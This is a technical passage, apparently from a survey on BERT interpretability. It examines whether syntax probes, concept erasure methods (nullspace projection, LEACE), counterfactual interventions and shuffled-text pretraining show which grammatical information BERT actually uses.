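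The first three methods also show less about BERT's original training than they seem to, because fine-tuning used up to 10,000 labelled sentences for each kind of licensor. When Warstadt and colleagues left one kind out of the labelled sentences, the correlation between predicted and true labels stayed above 0.9 for "if" clauses and for "not", but fell to 0.58 for simple questions such as "Has the guy worked with any teenagers?" Of the five methods, only the fill-in-the-blank test uses BERT with no labelled examples, so its uneven result is probably the best guide to what BERT learned from raw text. Warstadt and colleagues recommend using several methods, since a good score on one can hide differences that another reveals.

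### Building trees from predictions

Predictions can also serve to recover whole trees. *Perturbed Masking* (2020) describes a technique that needs no trained probe, which for the chef sentence works like this:

1. Hide "was" and record BERT's prediction in its place.
2. Hide "chef" as well, and record the new prediction for "was".
3. Measure how much the prediction changed. This is the impact of "chef" on "was".
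4. Do the same for every pair of words, in both directions, and put the results in a matrix.
5. Build a tree from the matrix, favouring links between words with a large impact.

Suppose BERT gives "was" a probability of 0.8 when only that word is hidden, 0.5 when "chef" is hidden too, and 0.78 when "stores" is hidden instead of "chef". The impact, measured as the drop in probability, is 0.3 for "chef" and 0.02 for "stores", so the tree should link "was" to "chef" rather than to its neighbour "stores".

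*Perturbed Masking* supports earlier findings from probes. This confirmation is useful because the technique has no parameters that could learn the task from labelled trees. Masking two tokens at once shouldn't be a problem for BERT, since its training sequences usually had several masked tokens.

However, word association and proximity can also produce impact, so impact alone doesn't show that two words are grammatically linked. The last step also produces a tree from any matrix, even a random one. As with trees built from attention weights, these trees are evidence of grammatical structure only to the extent that they are more accurate than a chain that links each word to the next.

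### Whether probe scores predict behaviour

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the models with the best syntax probe scores also make the best grammatical choices, as one would expect if the probes measure information that models use. The study covered 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. BERT wasn't among them, but seven similar models were, including two sizes each of RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

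Researchers have measured BERT's grammatical behaviour with BLiMP, a benchmark that Warstadt and others released in 2020. It has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself", and covers 13 grammatical phenomena. A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher score. For models like BERT, this score is the pseudo-log-likelihood.

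Agarwal and colleagues trained three syntax probes on each model. One was Hewitt and Manning's structural probe. Another replaced its matrix with a rotation followed by a separate scaling of each coordinate. The third predicted each word's governor, so it also recovered the direction of the links. They applied the probes to the acceptable BLiMP sentences and fitted a straight line across the 32 models:

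$$\text{BLiMP accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \times \text{probe score} + \varepsilon$$

| Probe | Slope $\beta_1$ | p-value | Adjusted $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotation and scaling | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Governor | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means that a model with 10 more points of UUAS tends to have 1.3 more points of accuracy. The adjusted $R^2$ is the share of the variation in accuracy that the line explains, corrected for the fit expected by chance, so it can be slightly negative. The structural probe explains about 5%, and its p-value is too high to rule out a slope of zero. Even for subject-verb agreement, where syntax should matter most, its slope was slightly negative and not significant.

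Of the 13 phenomena, only pairs like "themselves" and "itself" showed a significant correlation, and they did so with both the structural probe and its variant. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that this reflects syntax, because a model with generally better hidden states could score well on both the probe and the pairs without one score depending on the other. They therefore trained a control probe that depends on the quality of the hidden states but not on syntax. It takes two words with the same part of speech and predicts the distance between their static GloVe embeddings. This control tests for a rival explanation of the correlation, unlike Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which measure how much a probe can memorise.

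The control probe significantly predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, with an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.299. Agarwal and colleagues infer that a probe unrelated to syntax can predict a grammatical score, so a single correlation proves little. Their caution is sensible, but the example is less surprising than they suggest, because knowing irregular forms depends largely on knowing individual words. The control also didn't explain the result for "themselves" and "itself". Adding it to the structural probe's regression hardly changed the slope (0.165 before and 0.168 after), which remained significant.

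### From many models to a single model

A lack of correlation between probe scores and accuracy across models is weak evidence about what happens inside any one of them. Suppose two models both depend on a syntax tree and both solve 90% of the pairs. One stores the tree in a form that suits a linear probe and gets a UUAS of 80, while the other stores it differently and gets 65. The probe scores don't predict accuracy, even though erasing the tree would lower both models' accuracy.

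The data also limit what the regression could find. More than half of the 32 models belong to four families (GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and T5), so the models aren't 32 independent cases. Agarwal and colleagues mention that the models' accuracies differ too little for the governor probe to predict them.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared results sentence by sentence, which tests more directly whether models use the structure that the probe finds. For four difficult sets, they identified the critical link in each sentence, such as the one between "prints" and "aggravate" in "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina". They then checked whether the structural probe found this link in the same cases where the model chose the right sentence. In three of the four sets, the two outcomes matched only 40 to 60% of the time for most models.

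The match rate depends heavily on how hard the two tasks are, so this figure could be better than chance even though it doesn't sound like it. If a probe finds 50% of the links and the model solves 90% of the pairs, the outcomes must match in between 40% and 60% of cases, and the rate reaches 60% only if the model solves every pair whose link the probe found. Interpreting the figure requires comparing it with the rate expected if the outcomes were unrelated.

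A more informative test compared each model's UUAS on sentences from pairs it got right with its UUAS on sentences from pairs it got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models with a significantly higher UUAS on the pairs they got right. This counts against the idea that a better tree usually means a better choice. However, UUAS averages over all the links in a sentence, while a minimal pair usually depends on one or two. Also, when a model gets nearly all of a set right, there are few failures to compare.

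These results are a good reason not to substitute a probe score for a test of grammar, though they don't show that models ignore the structure that probes find. Agarwal and colleagues didn't alter any hidden states, and they argue that without a correlation there was no causal link to look for. But a model can use information even when differences in how well a probe reads it don't predict the model's errors.

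### Grammaticality and sentence probability

A sentence's probability depends on much more than grammar. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people often make this mistake, and a long, grammatical sentence about a rusty key that no longer fits its keyhole could easily be less probable. Minimal pairs remove most of this problem by comparing two nearly identical sentences, but they don't show whether a model distinguishes grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in general.

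Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, looked for that distinction in the hidden states of six left-to-right models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. They took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and made damaged copies by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring ones. They then trained a linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies using the last token's hidden state. They tested the probe on BLiMP and two other sentence collections, none of which were used to train it.

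For the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, the acceptable sentence in a BLiMP pair had the higher probability (averaged per word) 78% of the time and the higher probe score about 84% of the time. The difference was larger when an acceptable and an unacceptable sentence were picked at random from all of BLiMP. The acceptable one then had the higher probability in about 60% of cases and the higher probe score in 76%. But probability did better than the probe, 86% to 78%, on pairs that test ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can supply.

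The probe seems to respond to grammar more than to general oddness. It did worse than probability on pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", where both sentences are grammatical but one is less plausible. The English-trained probe also worked to some extent in other languages, including Swedish, Russian and Chinese. BLiMP's sentences don't look like randomly damaged text, so the probe can't have succeeded just by recognising the kinds of damage it was trained on.

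Tests based on whole-sentence probability can therefore underestimate what can be decoded from a model's hidden states. This matters less for Goldberg's results, because he compared two forms of one verb in the same context. Wang and colleagues did not include BERT or any other masked model, and they did not test whether the six models use the information the probe extracts.

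## Removing or altering information to see whether BERT uses it

A linguistic property is decodable if a probe can predict it from a network's hidden states. The network uses the property if changing it in those states changes the network's predictions. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) describe the difference using two sets of features in a hidden state: $z_p$, which the probe uses, and $z_m$, which the rest of the network uses. The sets could be identical, overlap partly or share no features, and the probe could be equally accurate in each case.

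### Decodable information that a network doesn't use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks for the inference task MNLI on data in which a grammatical property couldn't help with the answer. For tense, they kept only sentence pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, about 70,000 of 393,000. They trained a second set of networks on an ordinary sample of the same size, then probed both sets for tense.

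The probes did equally well. For one recurrent network, they identified tense with 82.8% accuracy after training on past-tense pairs and 82.9% after training on ordinary ones, where guessing scores 50%. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similar. Much of this information came from the pre-trained word embeddings that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the figures for tense fell to 63.1% and 63.8%, still above chance and still nearly equal. (An automatic parser selected the pairs, so some present-tense sentences probably slipped in.)

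They also built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings, which had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less well when the network's hidden states were small. Training doesn't penalise a network for keeping information it doesn't need, as long as its hidden states have room for it.

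None of these networks was BERT, and tense and number help predict hidden words, so one can't assume that these features are useless to BERT. Ravichander and colleagues also suggest that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one.

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, looked for a similar gap in BERT-large after fine-tuning on MNLI. Models fine-tuned on this data tend to judge that one sentence follows from another if it reuses the same words. By that rule, "The chef thanked the guard" would imply "The guard thanked the chef". The HANS test set contains examples in which such shortcuts fail. After fine-tuning on 16,000 examples, the model still scored at chance on HANS, but a linear probe on layer 23 classified the same kind of examples with 72% accuracy.

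Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux conclude that the model keeps relevant information that its answers don't reflect, but the support for this is uneven. The probe scored 61% before fine-tuning, 70% after 1,000 examples and only 58% after 8,000, a fall that they can't fully explain. The probe was also trained on labelled HANS examples, so it may have learned part of the task itself. Another probe, which needs no labels and looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values, stayed at about 51% on HANS.

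### Erasing a property from a vector

To find out whether BERT uses a property, one has to change the property inside the network. Removing a whole attention head is a crude way to do this, since a head can carry several kinds of information. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced a finer tool, iterative nullspace projection, for removing attributes such as gender from text representations. For a property with two values, it works like this:

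1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Take the direction $w$ that the classifier relies on, scaled to length 1, and remove each hidden state's component along it: $h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$.
3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors, and repeat until no classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

Take a hidden state of only two numbers, $h = (2, 1)$, and suppose the classifier relies on $w = (0.6, 0.8)$. Then $w \cdot h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2$, and

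$$h' = (2, 1) - 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$$

The result has no component along $w$, because $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$. The classifier now gets the same input from every word, so it can't distinguish them.

One round of removal is rarely enough in 768 dimensions, because several directions can each contain some information about the property. The classifier has one direction for each label, so a single round can remove 41 directions when there are 41 dependency labels.

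### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used nullspace projection to test which properties BERT-base needs to predict words. They erased a property from the last layer's hidden states, passed the changed vectors to the output layer, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. They ran this test with the words visible, so that BERT mostly had to repeat them, and again with each word masked, as in BERT's training.

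Accuracy could fall because the vectors have lost so many directions, so Elazar and colleagues also tested removing the same number of random directions. If accuracy falls as much in that test, the original drop is not evidence that BERT uses the property.

The table gives the percentage of words that BERT predicted correctly. Fine tags are the 45 detailed parts of speech, such as "plural noun", and coarse tags are 12 broad ones, such as "noun". With nothing removed, BERT scored about 94% on visible words and 57 to 58% on masked ones.

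| Property | Probe accuracy, visible words | Visible, property erased | Visible, random directions removed | Masked, property erased | Masked, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Fine tags | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Coarse tags | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
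| Phrase starts | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| Phrase ends | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

Erasing the coarse tags gave the clearest positive result, because it did far more damage than removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues also count dependency labels among the properties that matter, but the evidence for them is poor. For visible words, the procedure removed 738 of the 768 directions, and random removal did nearly as much damage. For masked words, it removed a nominal 820 directions, which is more than exist, so both targeted and random removal erased the hidden states entirely.

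Phrase boundaries show most clearly that BERT doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can decode from it. A probe detects the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. But erasing this information slightly improved the prediction of visible words and worsened the prediction of masked words by less than a point.

Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance was only 0.085 (the paper prints 8.5), with a p-value of 0.87. Six cases are very few, and the number of directions erased per property ranged from 22 to 738. Elazar and colleagues warn that such differences make it hard to say which property matters more. The correlation depends on comparing properties this way, so it adds little to the result for phrase boundaries.

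In another control, they attached the correct label to each changed hidden state, as 32 extra numbers, and retrained the output layer. If the erasure removed only the intended property, this should restore accuracy. They call this a test of selectivity, but Hewitt and Liang use that term differently. For visible words, accuracy returned to 97.3% with coarse tags but only to 73.8% with dependency labels, so erasing the dependency labels had also removed other information.

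The control is lenient, since its 97.3% accuracy is higher than the original 94.1%. Retraining improves accuracy by itself, and a correct tag helps even when no information has been removed. Elazar and colleagues found that adding labels to the original hidden states and retraining raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points. So accuracy could recover fully even if the removal did some unintended damage.

### Which words and layers depend on the tags

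Erasing coarse tags affected some words much more than others. Accuracy fell from 82% to 17% for masked determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% for conjunctions such as "and", but only from 43% to 34% for nouns. This makes sense because English has few determiners, so knowing that the missing word is one leaves only a handful of candidates, whereas knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. In some sentences, BERT's predictions changed from "and", "of" and "a" to "rotate", "say" and "final".

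Elazar and colleagues also erased properties from earlier layers and let the rest of the network run. For visible words, erasing coarse part-of-speech tags did the most damage at layer 11, with a loss of 41 points. This needn't contradict Tenney and colleagues, who placed part-of-speech information in the lower layers, because the tags can still be decoded from higher layers.

The results were different for masked words. Erasing coarse part-of-speech tags had the largest effect around layer 3 and at layer 12, although a probe could read them accurately only near the top. Erasing phrase boundaries, which had little effect at the last layer, had more effect in the middle layers. A property may have little effect at one layer because BERT has already used it at an earlier one.

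### Erasing too much or too little

Nullspace projection assumes that the direction a classifier learns encodes only the property being removed. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that it often encodes correlated features too. If nouns tend to be rare words, for example, a classifier for nouns may also rely on how rare a word is. They prove that this can happen in classifiers that maximise the margin, the gap between the classes, even when the property's own features separate the classes perfectly. A correlated feature can widen the gap at the hardest examples, so the classifier will use it even though it doesn't improve accuracy.

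Suppose the first coordinate of a hidden state is 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs, and the second encodes rarity. The correct direction for the word class is $(1, 0)$, but the classifier finds $(0.8, 0.6)$. For a noun of average rarity, $h = (1, 0)$, the projection gives

$$(1, 0) - 0.8 \times (0.8, 0.6) = (0.36, -0.48)$$

The vector still encodes the word class, but more weakly, and its rarity coordinate has changed from 0 to −0.48. The matching verb's rarity coordinate becomes 0.48, so this coordinate now also encodes the word class. A second projection, along $(0.6, -0.8)$, would remove the remaining information about word class, but it would also remove the information about rarity, because both coordinates would be zero.

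Erasing a property can also erase features that correlate with it, which is a serious problem for amnesic probing. If BERT used a word's rarity, which correlates with word class, but ignored word class itself, erasing word class would still lower its accuracy. Comparing the result with the effect of removing random directions is a poor safeguard, because random directions don't single out useful features that correlate with the property. In experiments with four datasets, Kumar and colleagues found that nullspace projection removed more of the features needed for the main task when those features correlated more strongly with the unwanted property, and that the classifier could eventually only guess.

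Kumar and colleagues' theorem assumes that the property and the other features occupy separate coordinates, which is unlikely to hold in BERT. But they chose this assumption to make the classifier's task easier, so its failure would give little reason to think the problem goes away. The test with restored labels offers some protection, since a correct tag can't fully replace lost information about rarity.

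### More precise erasure

Part of the damage comes from repeating the projection many times. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes mean projection, which removes the direction between the average vector of one class and the average of the others. In experiments on gender, this single step made gender about as hard to extract linearly as 35 rounds of nullspace projection did, and changed the similarities between other words less.

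*LEACE* (2023) derives the smallest change that removes all covariance between a representation and a property. If the correct labels are available, the new vector is

$$X' = X - \Sigma_{XZ}\,\Sigma_{ZZ}^{+}\,(Z - \mathbb{E}[Z])$$

where $X$ is the hidden state, $Z$ the label, $\Sigma_{XZ}$ the covariance between them, $\Sigma_{ZZ}$ the covariance of the labels, and $^+$ a generalised inverse. In other words, one predicts the hidden state from the label by linear regression and subtracts the part of the prediction that varies with the label.

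Suppose a coordinate averages 3 for singular verbs and 1 for plural ones, and the two are equally common. The formula subtracts 1 from the coordinate for every singular verb and adds 1 for every plural one. Both groups then average 2, while the differences within each group stay the same. A related method learns the change from labelled text and applies it to unlabelled text.

For a property with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction, after rescaling to account for how the coordinates vary together. This gives both groups the same mean, which guarantees that no linear classifier can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) cautions that a linear score may still rank members of one group above members of the other more often than chance.

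*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated amnesic probing on BERT with all three methods. The table shows the percentage of visible words BERT predicted correctly after each one, compared with 94.1% before any information was removed.

| Erased property | Nullspace projection | Random directions, same number | Mean projection | LEACE |
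|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 86.8 |
| Fine tags | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 71.0 |
| Coarse tags | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 90.2 |

For dependency labels and fine tags, nullspace projection did less damage than removing random directions, so it provides no evidence that BERT uses either property. In this rerun, it removed 779 directions for dependency labels and 765 for fine tags, while the newer methods removed only 41 and 45. Erasing the properties with the newer methods always reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random directions, which left it at 93.7% or higher.

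The original conclusion still holds in direction, but most of the lost accuracy came from removing other information along with the target property. Erasing dependency labels lowered accuracy by 87 points in 2020 and by 7 with LEACE. The loss shrank from 82 points to 23 for fine tags and from 32 to 4 for coarse tags. Weaker erasure doesn't explain the difference, because a linear probe did little or no better than guessing the most common label after LEACE too. Restoring the correct labels brought accuracy back to about 97% for all three properties.

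These results don't fully answer Kumar and colleagues. If rarity correlates with being a noun, the average vectors of nouns and other words will differ in rarity, and both newer methods will remove that difference. The random control may also be too easy to pass, because differences between word classes probably lie along directions in which hidden states vary a lot, while random directions include many that hardly matter. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* describes a later method, SPLINCE, that preserves the covariance between the representation and the main task. This protects useful information, but in amnesic probing it might also protect the information whose importance is being tested.

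### Moving a verb into a relative clause

Erasing a property, even precisely, shows only that BERT predicts worse without it. Altering the property allows a more specific test, because researchers can use a theory of grammar to predict which mistake should follow. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues did this with relative clauses in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021). A relative clause describes a noun, as "that the guards like" does in "The chef that the guards like is happy".

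Choosing between "is" and "are" requires knowing that the verb is outside the relative clause and therefore agrees with "chef". If BERT uses the clause boundary, changing its hidden state to represent the verb as inside the clause should make it predict the verb form that agrees with "guards".

Ravfogel and colleagues first used nullspace projection to find eight directions that distinguish words inside a relative clause from words outside. They used matched sentences such as "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" and "My cousin liked the book and hated movies", where "book" is inside a relative clause only in the first sentence. They kept all the verbs in the past tense so that the directions wouldn't reflect differences between singular and plural verb forms.

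They then masked "is" or "are" in test sentences and changed the hidden state at that position in one layer:

$$h^{\pm} = h_N \pm \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{8} |w_k \cdot h|\, w_k$$

Here $h_N$ is what remains of the hidden state after erasure, and each $w_k$ has length 1 and points toward "inside". The plus sign places the verb inside the clause, and the minus sign places it outside. The strength of the change is controlled by $\alpha$, set to 4. The later layers ran as usual.

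With the vector $(2, 1)$ and the single direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ from before, erasure leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. Moving the vector to the "outside" side with $\alpha = 1$ gives $(0.8, -0.6) - (1.2, 1.6) = (-0.4, -2.2)$, the mirror image of $(2, 1)$.

In BERT-base, the change had the predicted effect in the middle layers. When the two nouns differed in number, BERT originally gave the wrong verb a probability of about 8% (counting only "is" and "are"). Placing the verb inside the clause raised this probability by up to 14 points, at layer 7. Placing it outside lowered the probability by at most 2 points, which is within the margin of error, but it was already low.

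Placing the verb outside lowered the error by up to 16 points in sentences that BERT had got wrong. This is limited evidence, because almost any disturbance might help with sentences selected for their errors.

The changes made no significant difference when both nouns had the same number or when there was no relative clause. Changes along random directions didn't produce the predicted pattern. Directions found with one type of relative clause also had an effect on other types, though a weaker one, so BERT seems to encode something these clauses have in common. BERT-large showed similar effects in layers 12 to 17.

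This is stronger evidence that BERT uses syntax than a drop in overall accuracy would be, because the edit produced a particular agreement error where English grammar predicts it. Probes could detect relative clauses accurately at every layer, but changing that information had the predicted effect only in the middle layers, so a probe can decode information from a layer even when BERT doesn't use it there.

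### Choosing between two parses

Tucker and colleagues edited whole parse trees. They used sentences with two valid structures and tested whether pushing BERT's hidden states toward one structure would make the matching verb more likely. For example, the blank in "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling" can be "were" if she saw both of them falling, or "was" if "the dog was falling" is a separate clause.

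They trained Hewitt and Manning's distance and depth probes on a version of BERT-large, along with distance probes that had two or three layers. They then kept the probe fixed and adjusted the hidden states by gradient descent until the probe's prediction matched the chosen tree as closely as possible. Finally, they passed the adjusted hidden states through the remaining layers.

Edits based on the distance probes changed BERT's predictions as expected. With the three-layer probe, adjusting hidden states in layers 6 to 14, among others, toward the plural structure significantly raised the probability of plural verbs. The results were similar for "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", where a word like "she" fits one structure and a word like "immediately" fits the other. Edits based on the depth probe had no consistent effect, even though that probe also scored well on ordinary text.

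Tucker and colleagues infer that BERT uses something like distances in the tree when it predicts masked words. Their result gives Hewitt and Manning's geometry some of the causal support it lacked. However, the linear distance probe had less effect than the multilayer ones, so BERT may use information about trees that a linear map captures only in part. This is a reason to try complex probes when studying what information a model uses.

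The same edits had small and inconsistent effects on a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions. Given "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge", the model had to say who was desperate. The effects depended more on which layer the researchers edited than on which structure they chose. They suggest that this model may not use syntax for its answers, but acknowledge that they can't prove it, because the model could use syntax in a form that their probes didn't find.

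### Information that linear erasure misses

All the erasure methods used on BERT above remove only information that a linear classifier can detect. Suppose nouns have the vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and verbs have $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, all equally often. Both classes average $(0, 0)$, so LEACE removes nothing. But checking whether the two signs match still separates the classes, and BERT's feed-forward networks can compute such non-linear functions.

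Later layers can also rebuild a property from other information. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse tags from one of the first seven layers but left the words visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points, probably because those layers could recover many tags from the words and their context.

If erasing a property has no effect, BERT may still use it in another form. Ravfogel and colleagues make the same point about their edits and advise more caution with negative results than with positive ones.

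*Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to erase more by following the gradients of a neural classifier instead of a fixed linear direction. Its method also avoids a problem with repeated linear projection, which shortens the vectors and can eventually reduce them to zero. However, *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) found non-linear methods more reliable than linear ones only in early and middle layers. Every method it tested traded completeness (how thoroughly it changes the target property) against how well it leaves other properties alone.

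### Hidden states that BERT would never produce

An edited hidden state may be unlike anything BERT computes from real text. With $\alpha = 4$, the strength Ravfogel and colleagues used, the vector $(2, 1)$ in the example becomes $(-4, -7)$, more than three times its original length. The later layers never processed such vectors in training, so their output might reveal more about how they fail on unfamiliar input than about how they normally work. Erasure has the same problem, especially when it removes nearly all the directions.

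Ravfogel and colleagues can reply that the same kind of edit along random directions did not produce the same result, and that other values of $\alpha$ gave similar trends. Tucker and colleagues consider a related worry, that their method resembles adversarial attacks, which make tiny, meaningless changes to an image so that a network misclassifies it. They reply that they only moved hidden states between valid readings of an ambiguous sentence, and that BERT's predictions changed to fit the chosen reading.

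These replies make it unlikely that simple damage explains the results, but they don't show that the edited vectors are realistic. Altering a property seems safer than erasing it, because a real verb can be inside or outside a relative clause, but no real word lacks a part of speech. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* found that methods that alter a property were more complete and reliable than methods that remove it, even when the procedures were otherwise almost identical. The most reliable methods also had the most consistent effects on the model's predictions.

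## Retraining BERT to find out what it needs

Erasing or editing information in BERT's hidden states can show that the finished network depends on it, but not whether BERT needed it while learning or whether a second BERT trained the same way would contain it. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* that a structure may be a side effect of training, with no function. It may also be left over from an earlier stage, like the human tailbone, but so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it does damage. To test such explanations, researchers train new networks under changed conditions, which takes far more computation than training a probe.

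### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

Sceptics suspect that BERT mostly learned which words tend to occur together. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, tested this by pretraining RoBERTa-base on books and Wikipedia articles with the words in the wrong order. English relies on word order to mark who does what, so shuffling a sentence destroys much of its grammar but keeps the same words together. They compared several conditions with normal training:

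- Shuffled words: every word in a sentence moves to a new place.
- Shuffled groups: some runs of two, three or four neighbouring words stay together, and the order of everything else changes.
- Random words: each word comes from anywhere in the corpus, drawn by frequency, so even the company a word keeps is meaningless.
- No positions: the text is normal, but the network lacks the vectors that mark each token's position, its only source of word order.

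The researchers trained three networks per condition, each with a different random seed, and fine-tuned all three on normal text. The table gives percentages. PAWS is a paraphrase task with pairs like "The chef thanked the guard" and "The guard thanked the chef". The parsing column shows how often a neural probe found a word's governor in the Penn Treebank. The last column covers Wikipedia sentences with a noun between the subject and verb, where guessing would score 50%.

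| Pretraining | MNLI | PAWS | Parsing probe | Verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 86.1 | 94.5 | 87.0 | 91.2 |
| Shuffled groups of four | 83.8 | 94.3 | 85.6 | 66.9 |
| Shuffled words | 82.6 | 89.7 | 79.4 | 59.0 |
| Random words | 71.9 | 58.6 | 80.1 | 65.4 |
| Normal text, no positions | 63.4 | 57.2 | – | – |
| None | 65.7 | 56.6 | – | – |

Pretraining on shuffled words lowered average accuracy by only 3.3 points across PAWS and the GLUE tasks scored by accuracy, while pretraining on random words lowered it by 18. Sinha and colleagues conclude that word co-occurrence explains most of what pretraining contributes to these tasks.

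The networks could still learn word order during fine-tuning. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning text too, and tested on normal sentences, accuracy hardly changed on two tasks but fell noticeably on the others, including PAWS. Some benchmark tasks therefore require very little knowledge of word order, and for others the network can learn enough from the labelled examples.

The parsing results are a problem for probing. The network trained on random words had never seen a real sentence, yet the probe scored 80.1 on it, only 7 points less than on the normal network. The probe itself was trained on about 40,000 parsed sentences, so it can apparently learn most of the task from which words appear and where. The shuffled network even scored higher than the normal one, 40.2 to 36.0, at estimating the depth of a syntax tree, one of the tasks Jawahar and colleagues had used to study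 BERT's layers.

Tests of verb agreement, which require no probe, distinguished the networks much better, except on sentences whose content words had been replaced at random. On those, the normal network scored 68.7 and the shuffled one 68.1, but the scores varied so much between seeds that the comparison is nearly useless.

These results are good evidence that a high GLUE score doesn't require grammar learned in pretraining. They don't show that BERT itself learned only co-occurrence, because a network with access to word order may solve the same tasks differently. The gap between 91.2 and 59.0 on agreement suggests that normal training teaches some grammar, which GLUE barely measures.

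One could object that the shuffled networks learned to put the words back in order. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (2021) reports that shuffling the input lowers scores on nearly all GLUE tasks, but that the loss is small or absent if a language model first predicts the original order. Sinha and colleagues reply that their networks' poor agreement scores make accurate reordering unlikely. They add that a network could recover only the most probable order, while syntax depends on the actual order. For example, a network given the shuffled words of "the chef thanked the guard" could not determine who thanked whom.

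### Word order that survives shuffling

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, examined the same networks and found that the shuffling had left traces of the original order. The most important trace comes from the tokeniser. Sinha and colleagues shuffled whole words before splitting them into pieces, so the two pieces of "flightless", "flight" and "less", always stayed next to each other in the right order. A network can learn from such pairs that neighbouring positions belong together.

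Shuffling also leaves traces of the original word order in short sentences. There are only two ways to shuffle "Chefs cook well" so that no word keeps its place, "cook well chefs" and "well chefs cook", and each preserves one of the original pairs of neighbours. Sentence length also affects where words appear, because some words, such as "thank", are common in very short sentences and so occur near the beginning and the end.

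To check these explanations, Ravishankar and colleagues trained much smaller networks on 100,000 sentences and compared the networks' learned position vectors. Shuffling after tokenisation left some order information, but less than shuffling before it. The pattern disappeared when they drew all the tokens at random and came back when short and long sentences used different vocabularies.

They also trained a linear classifier on 2,000 examples to tell which of two words came first in a normal sentence. It was right 81.5% of the time with the normal network, 66.0% with the shuffled one and 50.4% with the one that had no positions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first two networks receive position vectors in their input and could pass some of that information upward without having learned anything about English word order.

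The shuffled network did much worse on harder tasks. In "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him", a reader must know who did the explaining to work out who "he" is. On problems of this type, the normal network scored 73.5%, the shuffled one 62.9% and the one without positions 63.1%. Shuffling lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points across six such context-sensitive tasks, compared with 1.75 on two others. Two of the tasks with the largest losses use datasets whose creators filtered out examples easily solved from word associations.

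The shuffled networks had some access to local word order, so their scores overstate what co-occurrence alone can achieve. But Ravishankar and colleagues don't dispute that these networks do nearly as well on GLUE. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) later retested the same networks on word analogies. Again, shuffling changed the scores only slightly, sometimes improving them, while removing the position vectors lowered them substantially.

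### Twenty-five reruns of BERT

Most of the findings about BERT come from one or two trained networks that Google released in 2018. Training starts from random parameters and presents the text in random order, so another run would have produced a different network. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained BERT-base 25 times with different random seeds and published all 25 networks. They distinguish conclusions about a single trained network, which they call an artifact, from conclusions about the procedure that produced it.

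On most GLUE tasks, the original BERT scored within the range of the 25 reruns. It beat all of them at matching duplicate questions and did worse than all of them on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a text. These two exceptions may not be due to chance, because Google's exact dataset was unavailable and the reruns trained for two million steps instead of one million.

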